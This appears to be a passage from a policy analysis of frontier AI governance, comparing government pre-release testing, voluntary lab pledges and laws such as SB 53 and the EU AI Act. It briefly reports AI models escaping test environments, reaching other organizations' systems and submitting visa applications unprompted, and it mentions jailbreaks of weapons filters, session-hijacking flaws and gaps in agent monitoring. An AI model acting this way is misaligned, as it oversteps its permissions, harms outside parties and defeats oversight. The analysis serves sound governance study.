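The law firm WilmerHale reads the order the same way in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, noting that it contains no mandatory safety testing and no government veto over a launch. The firm also warns that voluntary terms like these may later appear in government contracts, where suppliers would have to accept them.

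The order rules out using its testing section to create a mandatory license, but it leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact. Ten days later, Commerce was therefore able to bar foreigners from using two Anthropic models without contradicting the order. A lab can refuse a test without breaking any law, but it can't be sure that officials won't then use another power against it.

The government has used firmer language about reporting accidents. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's website. The leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, responded that all AI companies must report such incidents immediately and that this was "not optional". But Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, found no explanation of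 how officials would enforce the requirement or what the penalty would be. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting a week later, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

The model sent those applications in May and August, while Anthropic was still testing it. A government test just before launch comes too late to prevent such harm, as does delaying the release.

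### Two agencies with the same powers

CAISI and UK AISI do similar work and have agreed to share research and testing, but UK AISI is much larger. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* compares the two.

| | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $10 million to $15 million | Roughly $80 million to $90 million |
| Staff | Less than a third of UK AISI's | More than three times CAISI's |
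| Can it demand access to a model? | No | No |
| Can it block a release? | No | No |
| Flaws credited to it in the labs' reports on GPT-5.6 and on Mythos and Fable | None | Several |

The two figures for CAISI's budget differ because only one includes a loan from a government technology fund. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, counts only the $10 million that CAISI is due each year and puts UK AISI's budget at about eight times as much. Transformer adds half of the two-year, $10 million loan, for a total of $15 million, and puts UK AISI's budget at almost six times that. Both comparisons imply that UK AISI's budget is between $80 million and $90 million.

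The last row of the table comes from system cards, the documents in which labs describe a new model's tests and safeguards. It is the best public measure of what each agency found, but it probably makes CAISI look worse than it is. Labs can't publish findings from classified tests, and CAISI may have focused on measuring what the models could do, which would not produce a list of flaws. Its staff are also well regarded and include Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on making models follow human intentions. Still, a team with a sixth of the money will usually find fewer flaws in the same 30 days.

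UK AISI also seems to have more influence within its government than CAISI does. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. CAISI played only a small part in the American decisions of June 2026. According to Transformer, its director was briefed on the Anthropic models' abilities, and his office seems to have tested them days before they went offline. But the decision resulted from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet secretaries and business leaders, and the test results seem to have made little difference.

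### What labs fixed after government tests

Public records show three cases in which a lab changed something because of what government testers found. All three come from accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published in September 2025.

CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use websites on a person's behalf. OpenAI's engineers initially thought that other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. CAISI's testers then showed that an attacker could combine the flaws with another weakness to take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. Because CAISI found the flaws after the product's release, this was not a success for testing before release, although early access had helped the testers learn how the product worked.

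UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, before ChatGPT Agent or GPT-5 launched. It sent the company more than a dozen reports. In response, OpenAI changed parts of the products, adjusted how it enforced its rules and retrained some of its filters.

Anthropic let both agencies repeatedly attack the filters it uses to block weapons-related requests, including unreleased prototypes. The company redesigned the filters' basic structure in response to one of the jailbreaks they found, because a narrow repair would have left similar gaps open.

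These accounts come from companies that benefit from looking cooperative, but they are more convincing than most such statements because they describe specific flaws and repairs. ChatGPT Agent is the strongest case because OpenAI's own engineers had dismissed the flaws, so the company probably would not have fixed them that week without CAISI.

The count could be higher, because labs probably fixed at least some of the flaws that UK AISI found in GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, though Transformer does not report which ones. OpenAI's unspecified "many changes" to GPT-5.6 may also have included fixes that CAISI suggested. Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5 does not count, because Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak it addresses.

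These three cases show that testing can improve safeguards, but they give little indication of how often it does. CAISI alone had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and the public knows of a repair in only a small share of them. Some tests will have found nothing that needed fixing, and labs keep many repairs private.

That jailbreak also shows that government testers miss problems. Private testers can do similar work if a lab gives them access. OpenAI let METR, an independent evaluator, examine its system for monitoring its own AI agents, and METR reported several gaps in October 2026.

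### Who CAISI answers to

Government testing is useful only if the testers can report bad results. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became head of CAISI, and the White House removed him after four days. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. Burns would have been judging a former employer's models, which was a reasonable objection to his appointment, but the government could have kept him out of decisions about Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been CAISI's acting director since then.

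In June the administration told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do, according to *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026). In August, members of Congress began asking why.

Security is a plausible reason. Criminals could use a detailed report to learn which model is best for attacking a network, and Chinese labs could use it to learn how far behind they are. But CAISI kept publishing reports on Chinese models. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists one on GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16, and CAISI published its findings on Kimi K3 in July. Anyone can download GLM-5.2's weights, so a report on its abilities would be at least as useful to a criminal as one on an American model that its developer can monitor and shut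 off. CAISI therefore looks more like it is protecting American companies than protecting secrets, although the NSA may also learn things from testing unreleased American models that it needs to keep secret.

CAISI's official duties include testing American models for national security risks, but also guarding American technology against "burdensome" foreign regulation and helping ensure American dominance of international standards. Japan's nuclear regulator had the same conflict when it was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

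In the fall the White House became more closely involved with CAISI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that three senior CAISI officials would start answering to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the center. On November 8 the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former officials, wrote that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

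Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that political staff could soften or bury CAISI's findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money. The second group has a fair argument, because CAISI had tested the Anthropic models before the June decision and the people making it seem to have paid little attention. But an informal arrangement makes interference especially hard to detect, because nobody outside the government will know if a report changes between the testers' draft and the final version. The White House could get the same briefings while leaving the testers under a director with a fixed term and letting them publish at least a short verdict on each model.

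### The request to keep models from British testers

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI before release. It wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the labs shared models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

This is a serious reason when a model can find unknown flaws in software that the US government uses. Each additional group that holds an unprotected version could leak it, and officials may need time to fix the flaws first. But Britain's hospitals and banks use much of the same software, and UK AISI has the larger team of testers. Letting the Americans start a week or two earlier would have addressed most of the concern. Keeping the British out until release meant a lab might learn about a flaw only after criminals could use it.

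*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to UK AISI. Washington's request may not explain both refusals. Still, neither lab was legally required to follow that request or to let UK AISI test its models.

The administration reversed the request within about three weeks, according to a Telegraph report relayed by The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Labs could again give the British early access without angering Washington. UK AISI lost and regained that access without any change in the law or in its own work. An agency that depends on goodwill can lose access to the most important models because of a decision in another country.

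### Does information change releases without authority?

Government testing before release changes safeguards when the repair is easy. OpenAI could fix ChatGPT Agent in a day, and a company whose product can log in to people's accounts has its own reasons to keep attackers out. In the compliance condition, C < p × L, C was close to zero or even negative, so CAISI didn't need to threaten OpenAI and only had to show its engineers that they were wrong.

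Delaying a release is a much bigger sacrifice for a lab, and no lab is publicly known to have done so only because of something CAISI or UK AISI found. Both delays in June 2026 involved officials with other powers. CAISI's extra tests of GPT-5.6 mattered mainly because Lutnick, who could use export controls, was reportedly waiting for the results.

The obvious remedy, giving the testers authority or connecting them more firmly to officials who have it, would also give labs a reason to show the testers less. Suppose a lab thinks a full test, including the version without safeguards, has a 20 percent chance of leading to a stop order that would cost it $200 million, for an expected cost of $40 million. If it shows the testers only the finished model, the chance falls to 5 percent and the expected cost to $10 million. The lab would then share the version without safeguards only if withholding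 it would cost at least $30 million in some other way.

Labs could realistically worry that a voluntary test will be used as the basis for an order, because Anthropic let the government test Fable 5 before launch and still received the June order. A government that wants candid cooperation could promise not to use voluntary tests this way except in an emergency, but it would then have to let some flawed models go on sale. Or it could require access by law, so that a lab can't lower its risk of an order by hiding the unprotected version of its model.

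Congress has considered strengthening CAISI. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee took up in late June 2026, would write the center's existing duties into law and raise its budget to $20 million. It would also require a study of whether to move CAISI out of NIST and give it more powers. A draft of a broader bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorize $100 million and have CAISI license private auditors. According to Transformer, labs would have to hire one of these auditors but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

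Even the weaker bill would make it harder for a president to abolish the center or leave it without clear duties. More money would also help, since a larger team finds more flaws in the same 30 days and many of them are easy to fix. But if the testers find a flaw that would take three months to repair, neither bill would require the lab to delay the release.

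## Voluntary pledges and legal duties compared

Besides testing models, governments have tried to use pledges and statutes to set out in advance what labs should do. A pledge is a public promise with no legal penalty for breaking it, while a statute creates duties that officials can enforce. Since 2023, leading labs have signed three major sets of pledges with governments, and lawmakers in California, New York, the European Union and South Korea have made some of the same precautions required by law.

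### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight promises to President Biden's White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The promises included attacking their own models to find dangers, sharing information about risks, protecting unreleased model weights and reporting publicly on what their models could do. The White House set up no system for checking whether the companies kept their promises.

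*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the eight promises, such as whether a company had a program for catching insiders who might steal its weights. A company got a point only if it had published evidence itself by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 answers. They agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

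The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80, Google at 77 and Microsoft at 73. Apple scored lowest at 13 percent. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69 percent, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9 percent, but its scores for individual companies fit the lower figure.) The next lowest average, 34 percent, was for offering rewards to outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared nonpublic information with the government, through their testing agreements. But all 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps them market the models.

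A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. A lab could guard its weights well and publish nothing about it, since describing the defenses might help a thief. Some signatories also develop few models of their own. Other scores are too generous, because companies that made no images, video or audio automatically passed the questions about labeling them. The study also could not establish which precautions the companies would have taken without the pledge.

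Still, the pattern fits the compliance condition, C < p × L. Good security for weights is expensive (high C), nobody outside the lab can see it (low p), and a lab that neglected it risked only embarrassment (low L). The pledge's vague wording made compliance even harder to check. Japan's pollution control agreements could specify a fuel and its sulfur content, but the 2023 pledge used phrases like "empowering trust and safety teams", which one company could take to mean hiring 50 people and another to mean just offering encouragement.

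### The Seoul deadline

In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A framework explains which dangerous abilities a lab will test for, how much risk is too much and what the lab will do if a model reaches that level. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below their own limits. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu.

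OpenAI and Anthropic published frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind published one a few days before the Seoul summit. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, the Canadian company Cohere and the Emirati company G42 published theirs in early February 2025, just before the deadline. xAI met the deadline only with a draft, which covered future models, and didn't finish its framework until August. Mistral and Zhipu missed the deadline.

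Five companies published similar documents within about ten days of the deadline, so the deadline very likely explains the timing. This promise worked better than most of the 2023 ones because it named a document and a date, so anyone could see who was late. That made p close to 1, and since companies only had to write a document, C was low enough for a small L to be sufficient.

Nobody checked whether the frameworks were adequate, and a lab can rewrite its own. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless it already had adequate safeguards for them. It argued that stopping would not help if its rivals kept going. Whether or not that argument is right, a lab can drop a pledge just when keeping it becomes difficult.

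### The accord of September 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that models had got out of test environments or reached other organizations' systems. On September 29, President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a two-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

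Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company promised to do four things:

1. Monitor its models' abilities and alignment (whether they act as their developers intend) during training and deployment, and make sure they do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. Give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
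3. Have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work.
4. Have an independent committee of its board oversee this work and receive the reports.

The accord gave no dates, but on December 3 the companies agreed on some with the White House's Super Intelligence Force. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by December 31. It is to have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. The promise about the board is softer, since each company "will aim to" have its committee meet by January 31, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

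The accord has no penalties either. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he was also considering a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Semafor wrote that the December meeting "adds heft" to the accord (quoted in Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*).

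Voluntary pledges seem to put some pressure on labs when outsiders can check them. In January a journalist will be able to ask each company for the name of its auditor. A lab that has none will look bad and may annoy an administration that took two of Anthropic's models off the market in June. A lab that falsely told customers an auditor had approved its controls could also break ordinary consumer protection law. But a lab would break no law by openly missing every deadline or by hiring an undemanding auditor.

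### What an auditor would have to see

Under the accord, auditors check whether a lab's controls are "operating as intended". A very weak control could pass this test if the lab intended it to be weak. The timetable makes this worse, because the companies are to hire auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards. A useful auditor would therefore begin by judging the standards themselves.

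The auditor would also need complete records. Suppose a lab ran AI agents 10,000 times last month and its monitoring system missed 500 of those runs, or 5 percent. If the auditor picks 60 runs at random from a full list, the chance of finding at least one that nobody monitored is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

If the lab gives the auditor the monitoring system's list of runs, the auditor can't find any runs the system missed, however many it checks, because they aren't on the list. The auditor could check whether a list is complete by comparing it with records of the lab's chip use, since every run uses chips.

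Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors have access to such records. They say auditors may need to examine the model's internals, how the lab trained it, how the lab allocated its computing power and how managers made safety decisions. They also say auditors should be able to interview staff and should examine models that a lab uses only internally. Internal models matter because several of the summer's escapes happened during testing.

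Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the first, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. They recommend this level for advanced AI in general. For the leading labs, they recommend the second as the next goal, which gives auditors more access and requires less trust in the company. Only at the fourth could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company, and nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at the third or fourth level. The accord doesn't say which kind of audit the companies promised, so a signatory could claim to have complied after hiring a firm to read its policies and interview two managers.

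Secrecy makes deep access hard even for a willing lab. The lab doesn't want outsiders to copy its code, and the auditors don't want the lab to see their test questions, because it could train on them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a trial of one solution with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model. The software ran the test in a sealed computing environment once both sides had approved it. It was also supposed to confirm that the hidden parts of Google's code could not send the questions out. But rebuilding the model entirely from openly available parts was too much work, so the evaluators had to accept that "not all code could be inspected or allowlisted". The same job would probably be harder for a lab's best model.

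Who chooses the auditor matters as much as access. Under the accord, each lab hires its own auditor, as factories in Gujarat once hired their own pollution auditors. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between audit firms and labs. They also propose a body to oversee the auditors, like the one that oversees American accounting firms. The accord's four points include none of these measures. Under them, the auditor's findings go to the lab's own board, and no one has to publish them.

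Even a good audit goes out of date quickly. Last month's findings can be wrong once a lab changes a model's training or gives it new tools, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding and let it expire when they no longer hold. One audit a year would miss most of what a leading lab does.

### Four laws

California wrote the first American state law aimed at catastrophic risks from the most capable AI models. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, and asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which labs would publish more about their safety work, outsiders would check it, and the state would protect whistleblowers and collect incident reports. The report endorsed no particular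 bill. SB 53, the law Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, adopts much of this approach, though it is weakest on outside checks.

New York's RAISE Act is similar, while the European and South Korean laws also cover many other uses of AI. The table lists only their rules for makers of powerful models.

| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Maximum fine | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the main duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 |
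| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same large developers | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 1, 2027 |
| The EU's AI Act | Anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU; safety duties start at about 10²⁵ operations | Document the model and summarize its training data; for the largest models, also test them, reduce risks, secure them and report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2, 2025, with fines from August 2, 2026 |
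| South Korea's AI Basic Act | AI businesses that serve Koreans; safety duties start at 10²⁶ operations | Assess and reduce risks and send the results to the science ministry; tell users when they are dealing with AI | 30 million won (about $20,000) | January 22, 2026, with no fines for at least a year |

SB 53 also makes large developers send California's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. No earlier pledge had given a government that information. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, which makes detection more likely because insiders know things that no regulator could find out alone. But labs don't have to let outsiders test their models under SB 53; they only have to disclose how far they used outside testers.

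The lab also writes the framework that the law then makes it follow. Cofone (2026), in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, objects to the general trend of AI providers setting the standards for judging their own systems. Under SB 53, a lab can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A law that punishes only broken promises gives a lab a reason to promise less, or more vaguely.

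An early dispute over SB 53 concerned vague wording in OpenAI's own safety framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability as high, and the group said the framework therefore required extra safeguards against the model acting against its developers' wishes. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said it had meant the rule only for models that could also work alone for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. The attorney general's office, which enforces SB 53, would not say whether it was investigating.

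The EU law is vaguer but gives regulators much stronger powers. A code of practice that experts drafted for the European Commission in 2025 fills in the details. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta must still obey the law but has to show its compliance another way. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and, if necessary, order a company to withdraw the model from the European market. It has been able to fine model makers only since August 2026, and they have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

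South Korea's law has the smallest fine and the slowest process for imposing it. If a lab neglects its safety duties, the science ministry must first order it to improve, and can fine it only if it ignores the order. The ministry also promised companies at least a year without fines. The law still goes further than Japan's AI Promotion Act, which has no penalties.

### Attempts to override the states

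Congress can pass a federal law that overrides state laws, a power known as preemption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI as part of a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. On November 20 Republicans tried to add a similar provision to the annual defense bill, according to LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* (2025). That attempt also failed.

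Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025 that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states with burdensome ones. A president can't repeal a state law by order, so the White House (2026) proposed that Congress set a national standard to override state laws the administration considered too burdensome.

Companies reasonably object to following 50 different laws. But SB 53 and the RAISE Act are so similar that one framework could satisfy most of both. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing their duties, American labs would have only pledges at home, though they would still have to obey the EU's rules to sell in the EU.

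Supporters of the ten-year ban also warned that state rules would help China win the race to develop AI. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in 13 months, so any lead gained by dropping safety rules would soon vanish. But a small lead is also easier to lose through delay. Abiri's claim that good regulation can help innovation draws largely on studies of environmental law, which may not apply to AI. Still, the state laws mostly require documents and reports, which seem unlikely to delay a lab by months.

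Congress has not replaced the states' rules with stronger ones. A bill that would have made government review of advanced models mandatory stalled in the Senate in September 2026. The prerelease review in Trump's June order remains, but PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes it as voluntary. In *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid*, Arnold and Amdur (2026) argued in December that Congress has to act as well as the states, because AI is now central to national security and foreign relations. No state can negotiate with China, and none has a testing center like CAISI.

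### The same behavior under a pledge and under a law

Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that there was little evidence comparing voluntary rules with mandatory ones, because most rules of both kinds were so new. Three kinds of behavior now allow a rough comparison.

Labs have published safety frameworks under both voluntary pledges and legal duties. Several rushed to meet the Seoul pledge's deadline in February 2025, and some rushed again before California's SB 53 took effect. Anthropic published a framework for the California law in December 2025, and xAI issued a revised one at the end of that month. Since most leading labs already had a framework, the law added few new documents, but it changed what happens when a lab ignores one. Before 2026, the Midas Project could only have accused OpenAI of breaking a promise, not of breaking the law.

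Mistral is a cleaner comparison because it missed the Seoul deadline but signed the EU's code. The code requires a company whose models cross the EU's safety threshold to give the Commission its framework. The Commission can therefore find out whether a legal duty produced the framework that Mistral's pledge did not, although the public may never see it.

The law is also stricter about timing. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's first safety report about three weeks later. British members of parliament later accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises, while Google treated the early version as an experiment. SB 53 requires developers to publish the report by the time they release the model, which leaves less room for dispute.

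Incident reporting has the opposite problem, because the law requires too little. SB 53 treats a loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, so California law probably did not require a report.

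OpenAI disclosed the breach anyway. According to LawAI (2026), Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute also announced serious failures to contain AI agents within a few weeks. That is more disclosure than critics of voluntary reporting might expect. But nobody knows how many incidents the labs kept to themselves, and a lab that discloses one chooses which details to release and when. Mackenzie Arnold, who directs US policy at LawAI, said that voluntary reports had "proven insufficient" and called for mandatory reporting, with power to investigate.

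The EU's code uses a broader definition that includes serious cybersecurity breaches, which companies have to report within five days. So the same event could require a report in the EU but not in California. California could fix this by requiring companies to report a model's unauthorized access to another organization's systems even if no one is hurt.

Definitions take time, though. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that in 2022 Congress required companies to report serious cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, but four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. It also criticizes a 2026 proposal for governing advanced AI for attaching several duties to "severe risk" without defining the term.

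Outside testing has changed least. OpenAI and Anthropic already had testing agreements with the government before any of the four laws applied. SB 53 added only the duty to describe such testing. Under the EU's code, companies are expected to use independent evaluators for the riskiest models, but they can skip this if the model closely resembles one already shown to be safe or if they can't find qualified people. The labs that most readily accept outside testers were mostly using them already, so it is too early to credit the law.

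### What a fine is worth to a lab

OpenAI's revenue is about $50 billion a year, or roughly $95,000 a minute. At that rate, a lab would earn back California's maximum fine in less than 11 minutes.

| Law | Maximum fine for one violation | Time to earn it at $50 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | About $20,000 | 13 seconds |
| California | $1 million | 11 minutes |
| New York, after a first violation | $3 million | 32 minutes |
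| EU | $1.5 billion | 11 days |

The EU calculates its fine from the previous year's revenue, so for a lab that is growing quickly the real maximum would be lower.

As with Japan's planned fine, even a small penalty can work if the duty is cheap to meet and easy to check. Suppose a lab would spend $300,000 of staff time on a safety framework. Publishing one is cheaper than risking California's maximum fine of $1 million if the chance of being fined exceeds 30 percent, which it should when anyone can see that the document is missing. But if better security for the lab's weights would cost $30 million, the fine would be too small even if it were certain. The state could find more than one violation, but it would need 30 to match that cost.

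California would have to impose its fine 50 times to match the $50 million cost of delay in the earlier example. The EU's maximum fine would make delay the cheaper choice for the lab if its chance of paying the fine were above 3.3 percent. The Commission could also take the model off the European market, which might cost the lab more than the fine.

A lab that breaks a law risks more than a fine. A court finding that it lied about safety could frighten its business customers and help people who sue it over an accident. Many companies also obey laws because they are laws, and their lawyers tend to insist on it. Within a lab, managers can overrule a safety team that cites a pledge more easily than one that cites a law. These effects probably explain more of the compliance with SB 53 than the threat of a $1 million fine does.

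### The case for pledges

Governments can secure pledges faster than they can enact and enforce laws. The White House obtained pledges from six companies about two months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not fine the maker of a general-purpose model until August 2026. In those five years, chatbots grew from a research curiosity into products with more than a billion users, and lawmakers had to add the rules for general-purpose models halfway through.

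The labs also know more than legislators about which precautions work. A pledge lets them try several methods before anyone makes one compulsory, and drop any that turn out badly without waiting for a parliament to change the law. Wang and colleagues add that companies can pursue goals other than minimizing legal risk, and can use the same approach in countries with very different legal systems.

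A pledge can later become law. SB 53 required the kind of framework that labs had promised in Seoul, which was easier because many labs already had one and could hardly argue that it was impossible. The September accord mentions that its measures might eventually belong in laws or regulations. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026) accepts pledges as a step toward law but warns that treating them as permanent could lead to a decade of promises with no enforceable accountability.

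The warning is fair because a pledge can also delay a law. A legislator who would vote for mandatory audits may decide to wait and see how the voluntary ones go, and that wait could be long because the accord gives auditors no deadline.

### The case for statutes

A statute stays in force after the officials who wrote it leave office. Biden imposed a reporting duty on labs by executive order, so Trump could revoke it at once. The 2023 pledges formally survived the change of president, but the new administration had no particular reason to check whether companies were keeping promises they had made to Biden. A new governor of California who wanted to end SB 53 would have to persuade the legislature to repeal it.

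Statutes also cover companies that would never volunteer. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety, averaged 74 percent, and the other ten companies averaged 41 percent. Pledges thus seem to get the most from companies that already care about safety or their reputation for it. Pledges may also put those companies at a disadvantage if rivals that promised nothing can release models sooner, whereas a law places the same burden on both.

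Whether a law treats developers equally depends on its thresholds. A well-funded startup with no revenue is exempt from SB 53's main duties, however powerful its model is. A threshold based on the number of operations used in training can also go out of date as developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power. Bommasani and colleagues therefore advised lawmakers to make thresholds easy to change.

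Finally, a statute lets both sides take a dispute to court. If California fined OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI could defend its reading of its framework before a judge, and other labs would learn from the ruling what they had to do. Nobody can get a ruling on what "morally binding" means. Courts also protect labs from officials, which matters after a year in which the government tried to punish one lab over a contract dispute and approved another's customers one by one.

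Lawmakers could get much of the speed of a pledge by writing the duty into law and leaving the technical standard to an agency that can update it. For audits, the law would need to specify who chooses the auditor, which records the lab must open, when the report is due and what happens if the lab refuses. The agency could decide every few months what counts as an adequate test, without a new vote in Congress.
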